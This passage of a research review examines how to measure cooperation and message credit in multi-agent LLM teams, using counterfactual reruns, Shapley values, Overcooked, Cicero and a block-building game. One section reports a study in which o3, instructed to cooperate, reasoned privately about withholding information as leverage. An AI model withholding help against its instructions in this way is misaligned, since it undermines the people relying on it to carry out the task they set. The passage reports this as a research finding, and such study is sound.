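The result is unbiased only if the restored record contains everything that affects what happens next. If an agent keeps private notes that the program doesn't save, or has changed a website that the program can't reset, the reruns start from a different situation. The block simulator should be able to meet this requirement, because the agents work entirely in text and the program holds the board, the private views and the dialogue. The simulator chooses speakers at random, and a researcher can draw new ones in each rerun, which keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it noisier.

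Chen and colleagues tested how well a few reruns rank the alternative messages. With four reruns of each message, the ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh reruns. Two such reference rankings correlated with each other at only 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A critic, a model trained on the same reruns to predict a message's value without running it, had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference ranking.

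The method worked much less well for the opening message of a longer chain of agents. The researchers split the reruns of each alternative into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 for three and 0.01 for ten. They explain this with a simple ratio:

expected correlation = S / (S + 2N)

S is the variance in the true values of the alternatives, and N is the noise in an average of four reruns. For two agents, S was 0.077 and N was 0.023, which gives 0.63. For ten agents, S was 0.003 and N was 0.049, which gives 0.03. The noise roughly doubled, but the main change was that the opening message hardly mattered with ten agents. An early instruction in the block game is probably closer to the ten-agent case, because up to 19 more turns follow it and another Director can easily make up for a bad start.

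A researcher could rerun the game and measure only whether the Builder behaves differently, which requires no knowledge of the goal. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) discuss a similar measure from earlier work, which replaces one agent's action and records how much a teammate's choices change. They point out that it captures influence whether or not that influence helps with the task. For example, a Director who persuades the Builder to take down a correct wall has a lot of influence but makes a negative contribution. Zero influence is more informative, because a message that doesn't change what anyone does afterwards can't have contributed.

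### Silence, a neutral message or a typical one

The size of a message's contribution depends on what the message is compared with. Suppose a group finishes with 44% of the structure on average after a Director's actual message. It would finish with 38% if the Director said nothing, 40% if the Director said "Nothing from me this turn", and 46% if the Director sent the sort of message they usually send in that position. The actual message's contribution is then +6, +4 or −2 percentage points, respectively.

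The obvious baseline for measuring an utterance's contribution is silence. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a version of this baseline to train pairs in which one agent thinks and the other solves, comparing the joint result with the result when one agent is absent. Chen and colleagues object that deleting a message also changes the kind of input the next agent receives. An agent set up to receive a plan may do badly with a blank because the input is unusual, and the score then includes this effect as well as the loss of the plan. More reruns don't remove the effect, because it occurs every time. It shifts the scores of all the alternative messages at a given point by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can distort comparisons between agents or between turns.

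How much this matters depends on the game. In Nath and colleagues' version, one to three Directors speak on each turn, so the Builder is used to getting fewer than three messages. In VanderHoeven and colleagues' games, three instructions arrive every turn, so a turn with only two would be unusual.

A neutral message keeps the usual format, but it is hard to write one that conveys nothing. A Builder who reasons as Grice described may take "Nothing from me this turn" to mean that the Director's wall is finished.

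*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own typical behaviour as the baseline. It adapts aristocrat utility, a measure from 2001 that compares the result of an action with the average result if the agent chose again in its usual way. The adapted version is for agents that act in a fixed order, and it holds everything before the action constant while letting later agents respond to whatever replaces it. C3 similarly draws its alternatives from the agent's usual behaviour.

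Scoring each message against the agent's own typical message is useful in training because it shows which messages the agent should send more often. It is a poor way to compare Directors, because every Director's messages average zero on this score, however good or bad the Director is. To compare them, a researcher could have one reference model write the replacement messages for every Director. The score would then show how much better or worse each Director is than that model when working with the same partners. The partners' abilities would also affect the result.

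### Dividing credit between two Directors

Leave-one-out credit, which removes one message at a time, gives misleading scores when messages overlap or depend on each other. Suppose two Directors both see the green block at a shared corner and both describe it fully. The Builder can still place the block if either message is removed, so each Director scores 0 even though the board has gained a block.

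Suppose one Director, who sees only the end of a block, tells the Builder that it is yellow and where it goes. The other Director says that the block in that place is large and which way it runs, but doesn't mention its colour. If the Builder needs both messages to place the block correctly, removing either one loses the whole gain. Each Director therefore gets full credit, and the credits add up to twice what the group achieved.

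Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the gain so that the shares always add up to the total. The researcher imagines the messages arriving in every possible order, notes how much each one adds when it arrives, and averages over the orders. For two Directors, A and B, with v standing for the progress made with a given set of messages, A's share is:

½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

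| | Either message is enough | Both messages are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither), v(A), v(B), v(A and B) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Leave-one-out credit for A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| A's addition when A comes first | 1 | 0 |
| A's addition when A comes second | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley credit for A and B | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley shares divide the gain more fairly, but they are the same in both columns even though the two pairs of Directors behaved very differently. In the first pair, one Director repeated what the other had said, which arguably breaches the maxim of Quantity. In the second, each Director supplied something the Builder needed. Leave-one-out credit is a flawed way to divide the gain, but it does distinguish these cases. A researcher interested in cooperativity would do better to report all four values of v than either kind of credit alone.

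Shapley values also take many reruns to compute. Three messages in one turn form eight possible sets, and each set needs its own reruns. A whole game has 60 messages and more than 10¹⁸ sets, so a researcher could only sample some of the orders. Later messages also often refer to earlier ones. If B wrote "Yes, and it's the large one" after reading A's message, v(B) measures what happens when the Builder reads a reply to something no one said. Having B write a new message makes the conversation natural again, but A's score then includes the effect of the change in what B says.

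Any division of credit for a single result also gives credit for luck, as when the Builder guesses correctly after a vague message. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that existing methods often fail to separate an agent's skill from chance in its surroundings, and they combine Shapley values with causal inference to separate the two. For a message in the block game, the simplest remedy is to run the same situation many times.

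### How many reruns one message needs

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much the gain varied between games. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role with the baseline prompt and the exploration tool, the average gain had a standard error of 1.6 points over 40 games. A standard error is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number, so the standard deviation was about 1.6 × √40, or 10.1 points. The structures in Nath and colleagues' study average 23.2 filled positions, so one small block is worth about 4.3 points of completion.

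The usual formula for comparing two averages is:

reruns per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² / difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a spread of 10.1 and a difference of 4.3, the test needs about 87 reruns with the message and 87 with the alternative. A large block fills two positions, so it needs only about 22 of each.

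This assumes that the reruns are independent, that both conditions have the same spread and that the averages are roughly normally distributed, all of which seem reasonable. It also uses the spread between different games in place of the spread between reruns of one game, which is probably too pessimistic because the 40 games covered 20 structures and several starting states. If reruns from a single position had a spread of 5 points, 22 reruns per condition would be enough for a small block.

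Assuming that the message is worth a whole block is probably too optimistic. If a Director doesn't mention the green block on turn 6, someone may well mention it on turn 7, and the final board will be the same. If a message changes the outcome for one small block in only a quarter of the reruns, its average effect is about 1.1 points, and detecting that would take about 1,400 reruns per condition.

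Scoring every message in one game would take about 10,400 reruns, even at 87 per condition. At an average of 10.5 turns each, that is about 110,000 turns. Using the same unaltered reruns for all three messages in a turn would reduce this total by about a third. With 60 separate tests at the 5% level, about three messages would seem to matter even if none did.

Comparing more alternatives at once makes better use of the reruns. Chen and colleagues derive the variance of the noise in one message's score:

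variance = spread² × n² / [B × (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of alternatives and B is the total number of reruns. With two alternatives and 174 reruns, the formula gives the same precision as the calculation above. Four alternatives need 58 reruns each to reach that precision, so 232 reruns score four messages. In six arrangements of 2 to 10 messages, the observed noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted noise. But the formula covers only the noise from the reruns, and a different set of alternatives could still give a different score.

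### Simulating less of the future

Stopping each rerun early reduces the computation needed. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this in *CollabLLM* to train an assistant that helps people write documents, write code and solve mathematics problems. To score a reply, they continue the conversation with a second LLM that plays the user and knows the user's goal. They score each conversation as a whole and average the scores over several simulated continuations. In their experiments, they simulated one, two or three turns ahead, and simulating more turns generally gave better results.

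This kind of score can reward a clarifying question if the answer improves the document a turn or two later, but it does not count benefits that arrive after the simulation stops. The score is an expected result, so it measures a reply's contribution only when the researchers compare it with the score of another reply to the same message, as they do in some of their training.

The conversation score combines how well the result matches a reference solution, a penalty for length, and an LLM judge's rating of qualities such as engagement, so it still depends partly on a judge. The trained assistant improved most on the judged part. In document editing, its interactivity rating rose to 92 out of 100, from 62 for an untrained model told to ask questions, while its similarity to the target document rose only from 35.0 to 36.8. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study with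 201 real users, the training increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

Deshmukh and colleagues' method, COSAC, estimates the results of reruns with a regression instead of scoring them. The regression is fitted to a batch of finished runs and predicts the team's result from what each agent did. In the simplest version, the prediction is a sum with one term per agent. To credit an agent, COSAC generates the later agents' responses to that agent's actual action and to alternatives, then uses the regression to estimate the results. The credit therefore includes the agent's own term and any change it causes in what the others do. Generating the responses takes computing time, but COSAC doesn't have to run the real task again.

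In a simulated task with 16 agents, where the researchers could calculate the true credits, COSAC's squared error was about half that of C3 and a thirtieth of the error from giving every agent the team's whole result. But a sum of separate terms can't represent a gain that depends on a combination of actions. In one game, for example, two agents each choose one of four actions. They earn a point if both choices are odd or both are even and lose one otherwise, so neither choice is good or bad on its own. Agents trained with separate terms learned this game more slowly than agents that shared the team's result, but adding a term for every pair of actions made them learn faster. The two Directors, who each know half of what the Builder needs, are in much the same position, so a regression for the block game would need such terms too.

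Free text adds a further difficulty, because agents rarely send exactly the same message twice. For a team of four programming agents, Deshmukh and colleagues grouped messages by similarity of meaning and fitted the regression to the groups. The gap between the team's average score during training and the maximum was 61% smaller than with shared credit. The underlying comparison was statistically borderline (p = 0.051), and one of the ten programming tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. Grouping by general meaning may suit plans and code reviews, but it looks risky for block instructions. "Put the red block on the left" and "Put the red block on the right" differ by one word and would probably end up in the same group, even though one may complete a column and the other ruin it.

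## Separating cooperation from skill and from the partner

A message's contribution depends on who receives it, so even measuring that contribution exactly does not show how cooperative the speaker was. A team may make progress because one agent is very skilled, because one agent could have done the work alone, or because a good listener succeeds despite bad instructions.

In the block task, a team can reach 43% even if two of its three Directors send only encouragement, because the Builder can fill nine of the 21 wall positions if the third Director describes its wall perfectly.

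A team can also make progress without any useful talk. In the version built by Nath and colleagues, the Builder gets a list of up to five legal moves each turn and is supposed to choose among them using only the Directors' instructions. If two of the five are correct, a Builder that ignored every message and picked at random would be right 40% of the time.

A listener can rescue an unclear instruction. For example, a Director may say "put the blue one on top" when only one column is two blocks high. A Builder that works out where a third-layer block could go will find the right place, but a more literal one may not. VanderHoeven and colleagues' theory allows for such differences through the listener's capacity, but the rescued instruction gets the same progress score as a clear one.

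### Tasks that no agent can do alone

A task requires cooperation if it is solvable but no single agent could solve it alone. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) sought to identify the conditions that make cooperation necessary, both for teams of identical agents and for teams of differing agents. They showed that deciding whether a task requires cooperation is intractable in general.

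The Director cannot do the block task alone, but the Builder lacks only knowledge of the goal and could in principle succeed by guessing. With five colours and 21 wall positions, there are nearly 500 trillion possible structures even if all the blocks are small, so nobody will guess a whole structure. But a guess at one block's colour is right one time in five.

Partial progress therefore needs less cooperation than completion does. The two Directors who see the left and right walls cover 18 of the 21 positions between them, so a team could reach 86% progress while the third Director stayed silent.

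Molinghen and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in a grid world where agents must reach exits without being killed by coloured lasers. An agent can safely stand in a beam of its own colour, which blocks the beam for teammates behind it. For each layout, a program checks whether the agents can win within a time limit without such help. The researchers trained agents with five reinforcement learning algorithms on 500 two-agent layouts and tested them on 500 new ones.

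| Result on new layouts | Winnable without help | Help required |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that reached an exit | 81.0% | 29.4% |
| Games in which both agents did | 70.2% | 0.1% |

With the best algorithm, 43.6% of agents escaped from layouts that required help, but almost all of them escaped alone. Exactly one agent escaped in 86.7% of those games, and both escaped in only 0.2%. The agents had mostly learned to escape when they could do so without help. On layouts that were winnable without help, only 0.09% of the games in which both agents escaped involved any help.

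If a task requires cooperation, finishing it is good evidence that the agents cooperated, but partial credit isn't. Completion percentage in the block task gives partial credit, and nearly every team stops well before finishing the structure.

### Counting actions that depend on each other

Another approach is to look for help in the record of what the agents did. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, did this for Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. They count cases of constructive interdependence, in which one player's action sets up an action by the other that helps to reach the goal. The count works as follows:

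1. Describe each state of the kitchen as a list of facts, such as "onion on counter". Describe each action by the facts it needs and the facts it makes true.
2. Find pairs of actions in which one player makes true what the other player's later action needs. If one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, that is a pair.
3. Keep the pair only if the object ends up as part of the goal, such as a served soup.
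4. Discard the pair if the object merely went back and forth, so that the giver later got it back in the same state or the receiver had already had it in that state.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four AI agents designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They used two kitchens, one where a counter separates the players and neither can make soup alone, and one where either player can do every step. The table gives the average reward and the average number of constructive interdependencies.

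| AI agent | Cooperation required: reward | Interdependencies | Cooperation optional: reward | Interdependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 76.2 | 1.9 |
| MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41.1 | 1.4 |
| FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 22.6 | 1.0 |

Reward and interdependence correlated at 0.81 where cooperation was required and at 0.19 where it was optional. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable proxy for cooperation only where cooperation is required.

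Where cooperation was required, all four agents earned almost exactly five points per interdependence. This is the expected ratio if each soup is worth 20 points, as is usual in Overcooked, and three onions and a dish have to cross the counter to make it. The count is then close to the reward in different units, which would explain the high correlation. The correlation confirms that soup cannot be made there without handovers, but not that the AI agent was a good partner, since the human may have done most of the adapting.

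Where cooperation was optional, people set up between 52% and 67% of the interdependencies, and the AI agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the ones people offered. In the other kitchen, the agents failed to take up about 40%. A low count of interdependencies may mean that the team failed to cooperate or that it had no need to, as Molinghen and colleagues point out. Biswas and colleagues describe passing onions over the counter as the more efficient strategy, which suggests a failure to cooperate. But when they retrained three of the agents with an additional reward for interdependence, the number of interdependencies rose while task performance stayed about the same, which suggests that the extra handovers did not serve the task.

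The method does not transfer directly to the block task because the Directors act only by talking. A researcher could treat "the Builder knows that the top block is blue" as a condition that a message meets and a move requires. However, the Builder can place a blue block without knowing this, so the researcher would have to check whether the message affected the move.

### Messages that change nothing

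Researchers who train agents to invent their own signals met this problem years before LLM teams became common. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions for communication:

- **Positive signalling:** an agent's messages depend statistically on what it has observed or what it does.
- **Positive listening:** at least one message changes how the agent that receives it behaves.

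A Director signals if its messages vary with what is on its wall, and the Builder listens if a different message would have changed its move.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can signal without listening to each other. They trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent picks an action and a payoff table determines the rewards. The table changed every round, and the agents exchanged symbols before acting. The symbols carried information about the sender's next action, with a mutual information of 0.202 in the smallest games. The researchers then trained other pairs, replacing each symbol with a random one before the partner saw it. The mutual information was 0.198, and the average reward was 1.42 instead of 1.43, so the real messages had made no difference.

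The correlation arose because the same layers of each agent's network produced both its action and its message. When the researchers used separate networks for the two, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues consider it a strong sign of communication when agents trained with a channel earn more reward than agents trained without one. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes, however, that a channel also gives the network extra capacity, which may help agents learn even if they never use it to communicate. Lowe and colleagues warn against comparing teams by reward, because one team may earn more by acting better without communicating better. They also warn against removing the channel after training. The agents then receive unfamiliar blank input, so a fall in performance is weak evidence that they were communicating. Lowe and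 colleagues therefore recommend replacing messages to see whether the receiver acts differently.

This work is now mainly of historical interest as evidence of what agents can do, but the distinction still holds. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement, since a single influential message satisfies it, and adds a version that accounts for the listener's sensitivity. LLMs already share a language, so meaningless symbols are less of a concern, but their words can still be a poor indicator of how well they work together.

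In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of LLM agents household tasks and did not let them send messages. In half the conditions, each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. Agents that made predictions mentioned their partner in 55–100% of their planning steps, compared with 10–53% for agents that did not, but their success rate was lower in 15 of 16 comparisons. The researchers suggest that agents left work undone because they wrongly expected their partner to do it.

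The trained Directors in the block task, whose descriptions improved far more than the buildings did, may be a milder case.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move at the same time. Cicero, an AI player that Meta introduced in 2022, scored more than twice the human average in an online league, but it was unclear how much its messages contributed. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in two ways in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

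They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the better of the other two types added 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. The content of the messages therefore hardly mattered in these games. This may be partly because copies of one system can predict each other well without talking, so the result is weaker evidence about Cicero's messages to people.

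The researchers then ran 24 games in which copies of Cicero played against two to four people, and Cicero won 20 of them. To measure persuasion, they recorded each player's intended moves before the negotiation. A message counted as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move it suggested but then made it. People's attempts to persuade other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's attempts to persuade people. Along with the first experiment, this is good evidence that Cicero won mainly through strategy.

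The persuasion measure may credit a message when the player dropped a plan for unrelated reasons, and about a fifth of the cases that the program flagged as persuasion were wrong. The program also flagged people for breaking commitments to Cicero more often than it flagged Cicero for breaking commitments to them (1.2% of messages against 0.76%), but that difference is hard to trust because only about half of the flagged cases were real. Persuasion is also not the same as cooperation, since a Diplomacy player may persuade a rival to make a disastrous move.

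These results come from a 2022 system and are weak evidence of how well newer models negotiate. The before-and-after comparison is still useful. In the block simulator, a researcher could ask the Builder what it would do, show it the Directors' messages, and compare its answer with what it then does.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Later work goes further by having a program take over one side of the exchange. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) does this in a setting designed to make cooperation easy. Ten copies of the same LLM work for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information spread among them, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public list shows who holds what. Asking and sending are free, and a sender keeps its own copy. An agent earns revenue only from its own tasks, so it neither gains nor loses by helping,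 but it is instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

The researchers use five measures:

- **Total tasks** is the measure of progress. A script that always asks, sends and submits at the first opportunity completes 204 tasks on average, and this serves as the ceiling.
- **Messages per task** shows how much communication the group used.
- **The Gini coefficient** shows how unevenly completed tasks are spread among the agents.
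- **Response rate** is the number of truthful sends as a percentage of requests. It can exceed 100% if agents send things unasked.
- **Pipeline efficiency** is the share of tasks that agents submit once they have all four pieces.

To separate cooperation from competence, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the process at a time. In one condition, the program makes every request and the agents only decide what to send, so a low score should mean they are withholding or delaying help. In the other, the program answers every request truthfully and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score should mean they are not competent. All the figures in the table except the response rate are percentages of the ceiling.

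| Model | Normal game | Response rate | Program makes requests (tests cooperation) | Program answers requests (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 108.1% | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 87.7% | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 94.6% | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 52.0% | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 45.4% | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 65.9% | 86.4 | 25.6 |
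| o3 | 16.9 | 60.1% | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 77.0% | 30.1 | 14.4 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash made similar progress in the normal game but had opposite weaknesses, which can't be seen from total tasks alone. GPT-5-mini did nearly everything right when the program supplied the information, but it was bad at supplying information to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but was bad at asking for it and at submitting.

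The evidence of uncooperative behavior is strongest for o3, a capable reasoning model from OpenAI. In 39.3% of its private reasoning notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. When the researchers paid senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the ceiling.

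The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 94.6% of requests in the normal game, yet its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the program made the requests instead. If o3-mini were simply unwilling to help, it should also have refused requests in the normal game. The program asks every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the number of requests. Yadav and colleagues write that technical limitations cannot explain these shortfalls, but that claim seems too strong for o3-mini.

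The remedies don't match the diagnoses neatly either. GPT-5-mini's main problem was sharing, but it gained more from explicit instructions (99%) than from the bonus (75%). This is understandable because the instructions tell agents to send what others ask for, as well as when to ask and submit.

Yadav and colleagues also found no clear relationship between general capability and performance in the game (a correlation of 0.16). This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because they tested only eight models, all from 2025. The study does show that a capable model can withhold help that it would lose nothing by giving when instructed to cooperate.

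A similar split would work for the block task. A scripted Builder that did exactly what each message said would test the Directors, and scripted Directors that always gave a clear and correct next step would test the Builder. The scripted Builder would be harder to write because it would have to interpret free text, whereas Yadav and colleagues' agents exchange labelled pieces of information.

### Changing the partner

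Using a fixed partner is a simpler control. Nath and colleagues paired all 15 of their Director models with the same Builder, so a difference in scores cannot be due to one model having a more able Builder.

VanderHoeven and colleagues' results allow a rough check of how much each role matters. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder and no exploration tool, replacing GPT-4.1-mini Directors with GPT-5.4-mini raised the average gain in completion by 4.0 points under the baseline prompt, 2.2 under the literal prompt and 4.8 under the pragmatic one. Then replacing the Builder with GPT-5.4-mini as well lowered the gains by 1.8, 0.6 and 2.2 points. The standard errors of these differences are just under 2 points, so only the increases of 4.0 and 4.8 points are clearly more than noise. They suggest that the better results came from the Directors, not the Builder. To be more confident, one would also need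 games with GPT-4.1-mini Directors and a GPT-5.4-mini Builder.

Testing with one fixed partner does not show whether the ranking would hold with another. In Overcooked, the ranking changed when the partner changed. The table shows the average rewards that Biswas and colleagues report for the kitchen where cooperation was optional.

| AI agent | With a copy of itself | With a model of human play | With a scripted partner | With people |
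|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 36 | 76 |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 43 | 50 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 0 | 41 |
| FCP | 60 | 100 | 0 | 23 |

HSP was the best agent with the model of human play and tied for worst with the scripted partner. The scripted partner only puts onions on the counter, so the other player has to cook and serve them, but HSP never picked one up. A researcher who tested HSP with only one of these partners could have judged it excellent or useless, depending on the partner.

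A panel of varied partners reduces this risk, but the average depends on who is in the panel. Five Builders from the same model family may all make the same allowances for vague instructions, and an agent that does badly with one unusual partner can still have a good average. Reporting the lowest score and the spread as well would help, as would including human partners if the agents will work with people. In the block task, the other two Directors are also partners and should vary along with the Builder.

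A full-information ceiling is the gain a Builder makes alone when it has all the information. Comparing a team's gain with this ceiling controls for the difficulty of the task and the model's ability to carry it out. The best GPT-4.1-mini team under partial information achieved about 14% of that model's ceiling. The comparison does not show who is responsible for the shortfall, since the Directors may have left something out or the Builder may have ignored them.

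Runs without communication show how much a team can do without talking. For agents that learn to use a channel, Lowe and colleagues recommend training a separate team that never had one. This isn't practical for LLMs that already know how to talk, so the researcher can either silence them or replace their messages with ones that have no useful content. Random messages from other games, as in the Cicero experiment, keep the usual format. In the block task, however, they would often name the wrong blocks and cause mistakes, which would make the real messages look more valuable than they are. It would be sensible to run both the silent and the replaced-message conditions.

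If talking and silent teams do equally well, the agents may still be cooperating by watching each other. When Szlatincsán and colleagues let agents who exchanged no messages see what a partner in the same room was doing, the share of unnecessary actions fell from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The Builder in the block task cannot cooperate this way, so any reliable advantage over a silent team must come from what the Directors say.

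## Where judged quality and task progress disagree

In the experiments by Nath and colleagues, Directors with better-rated messages usually built less, so task progress was not a good stand-in for the quality of communication.

The researchers compared seven proprietary models, which they call frontier models, with eight open-weight ones. None of the 15 is among the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini played the Builder in every game, choosing from its list of oracle moves, and also served as the judge. The table gives the judge scores, which run from 0 to 1, and overall progress after 20 turns. "Extra removals" is the share of turns on which the Builder tried to remove a block, minus the share on which the oracle called for a removal.

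| Director model | Private reasoning | Public message | Sufficiency of all messages | Extra removals | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.356 | 0.018 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.492 | 0.056 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.741 | 0.632 | 0.457 | 0.254 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.481 | 0.388 | 0.312 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.444 | 0.265 | 0.285 |
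| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.932 | 0.757 | 0.479 | 0.402 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.819 | 0.597 | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.257 |
| **Proprietary average** | **0.829** | **0.642** | **0.452** | | **0.387** |
| Mistral-7B | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.509 | −0.124 | 0.631 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.753 | 0.530 | 0.514 | −0.116 | 0.612 |
| Llama-8B | 0.744 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.080 | 0.586 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.673 | 0.507 | 0.481 | −0.084 | 0.578 |
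| Qwen-72B | 0.745 | 0.503 | 0.378 | 0.047 | 0.557 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.748 | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.229 | 0.476 |
| DeepSeek-Lite | 0.142 | 0.334 | 0.617 | −0.275 | 0.419 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.476 | 0.374 | 0.339 |
| **Open-weight average** | **0.658** | **0.502** | **0.499** | | **0.525** |

The judges rated the proprietary models' reasoning and writing higher, but those models made less progress. Nath and colleagues conclude that good individual communication is necessary but not sufficient for coordination. The table supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but not the claim that it is necessary, because Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress but had the lowest score for its messages.

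Single models strongly affect these averages. DeepSeek-Lite's score of 0.142 for private reasoning accounts for about two-fifths of the difference between the groups on that measure. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes sent truncated messages or none at all, which may explain its low message score. Across all 15 models, the message score correlates with progress at −0.60. Without Gemini 3 Flash, the correlation is about −0.50 and no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). If each model counts as one observation, the group differences in reasoning, messages and progress have p-values between about 0.05 and 0.1.

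The dataset is also smaller than it first appears. Nath and colleagues describe three runs of each model on each structure, but their tables include only one, which gives 300 games and about 5,900 turns instead of 18,000.

### What the judges could see

The reasoning judge answered seven questions about each Director's private notes. It saw the Director's view of the target, the board and the oracle moves, so it could check the notes against the facts.

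The message judge answered eight questions, including whether a message used information that only that Director could see and whether it was specific enough to act on. The judge had access to the Director's notes, the messages and the recent conversation, but not to the board or the target. A Director who misread the wall could therefore still score well if it described its misreading clearly. This is a serious limitation for a measure of cooperative talk, because the judge could not check whether messages met the maxim of Quality.

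The sufficiency judge answered six questions. The most important was whether a rational Builder could have chosen an oracle move from the messages alone. Scores for reasoning and messages were nearly the same whether or not the Builder made an oracle move, but sufficiency scores were much lower when it did not. Nath and colleagues take this as evidence that success depends on what the Directors convey collectively.

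That may be true, but the sufficiency judge saw the oracle moves and the Builder's reply, which explained its actions. A judge who knows that the Builder understood the messages will tend to find them sufficient. One of the questions is whether the reply shows correct understanding. Another, which applies only when the Builder did not make the right move, is whether vague instructions were to blame. As Nath and colleagues describe the scoring, a "yes" to this question also earns a point, even though it means the Directors were too vague. If the other five answers average 0.7, a "yes" raises the score to 0.75 and a "no" lowers it to 0.58. Scores for successful and failed turns are therefore not on the same scale.

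The question about a rational Builder correlates with progress at 0.67 (p = 0.007). The researchers don't report a correlation for the whole sufficiency score, but the averages in the table give about −0.14. The strong result comes from one question out of 21, and it would not have been significant if the researchers had adjusted for testing all of them.

To check the judge, Nath and colleagues had both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of turns. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.28 for reasoning, 0.40 for messages and 0.50 for sufficiency. The messages figure may be too high, since kappa averages only 0.32 across the eight messages questions. One question, which applies only to failed turns, raises the sufficiency figure with a kappa of 0.90. The other five sufficiency questions average 0.42.

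The two judges ranked the 15 models similarly on some important questions. The rank correlation was 0.75 on whether a Director used what only that Director could see, and 0.56 on whether a rational Builder could have found a correct move. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the scores. But the two judges come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, and no human rated any of the messages.

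### Correction spirals

Nath and colleagues propose that the disagreement arises because better communicators ask for too many removals. A Director who concentrates on what only they can see will notice mistakes that the others miss and ask the Builder to undo them. Three Directors may ask for three different removals, and the Builder spends turn after turn on them without getting closer to the target. The researchers call this a correction spiral.

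Some teams certainly tried to remove a lot of blocks. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Directors, the Builder attempted a removal on 46% of turns, although the oracle called for one on only 4%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 12% and 24%. The statistical case has four steps:

1. Models that made more use of their unique view made less progress (r = −0.575, p = 0.025).
2. Models with more extra removals also made less progress (r = −0.780, p = 0.001).
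3. Use of the unique view explains 33.0% of the variation in progress, extra removals explain 60.9%, and the two together explain 63.3%.
4. Among models with similar numbers of extra removals, the remaining correlation between use of the unique view and progress is −0.247, which is not significant (p = 0.374).

Nath and colleagues call this full mediation, meaning that extra removals account for the whole link between using one's unique view and making less progress. Fifteen models are too few to establish that, because a 95% confidence interval for the remaining correlation runs from about −0.69 to 0.33, so a large direct link is still possible. The models are also not fully independent, since four are versions of Qwen and three are versions of Gemini.

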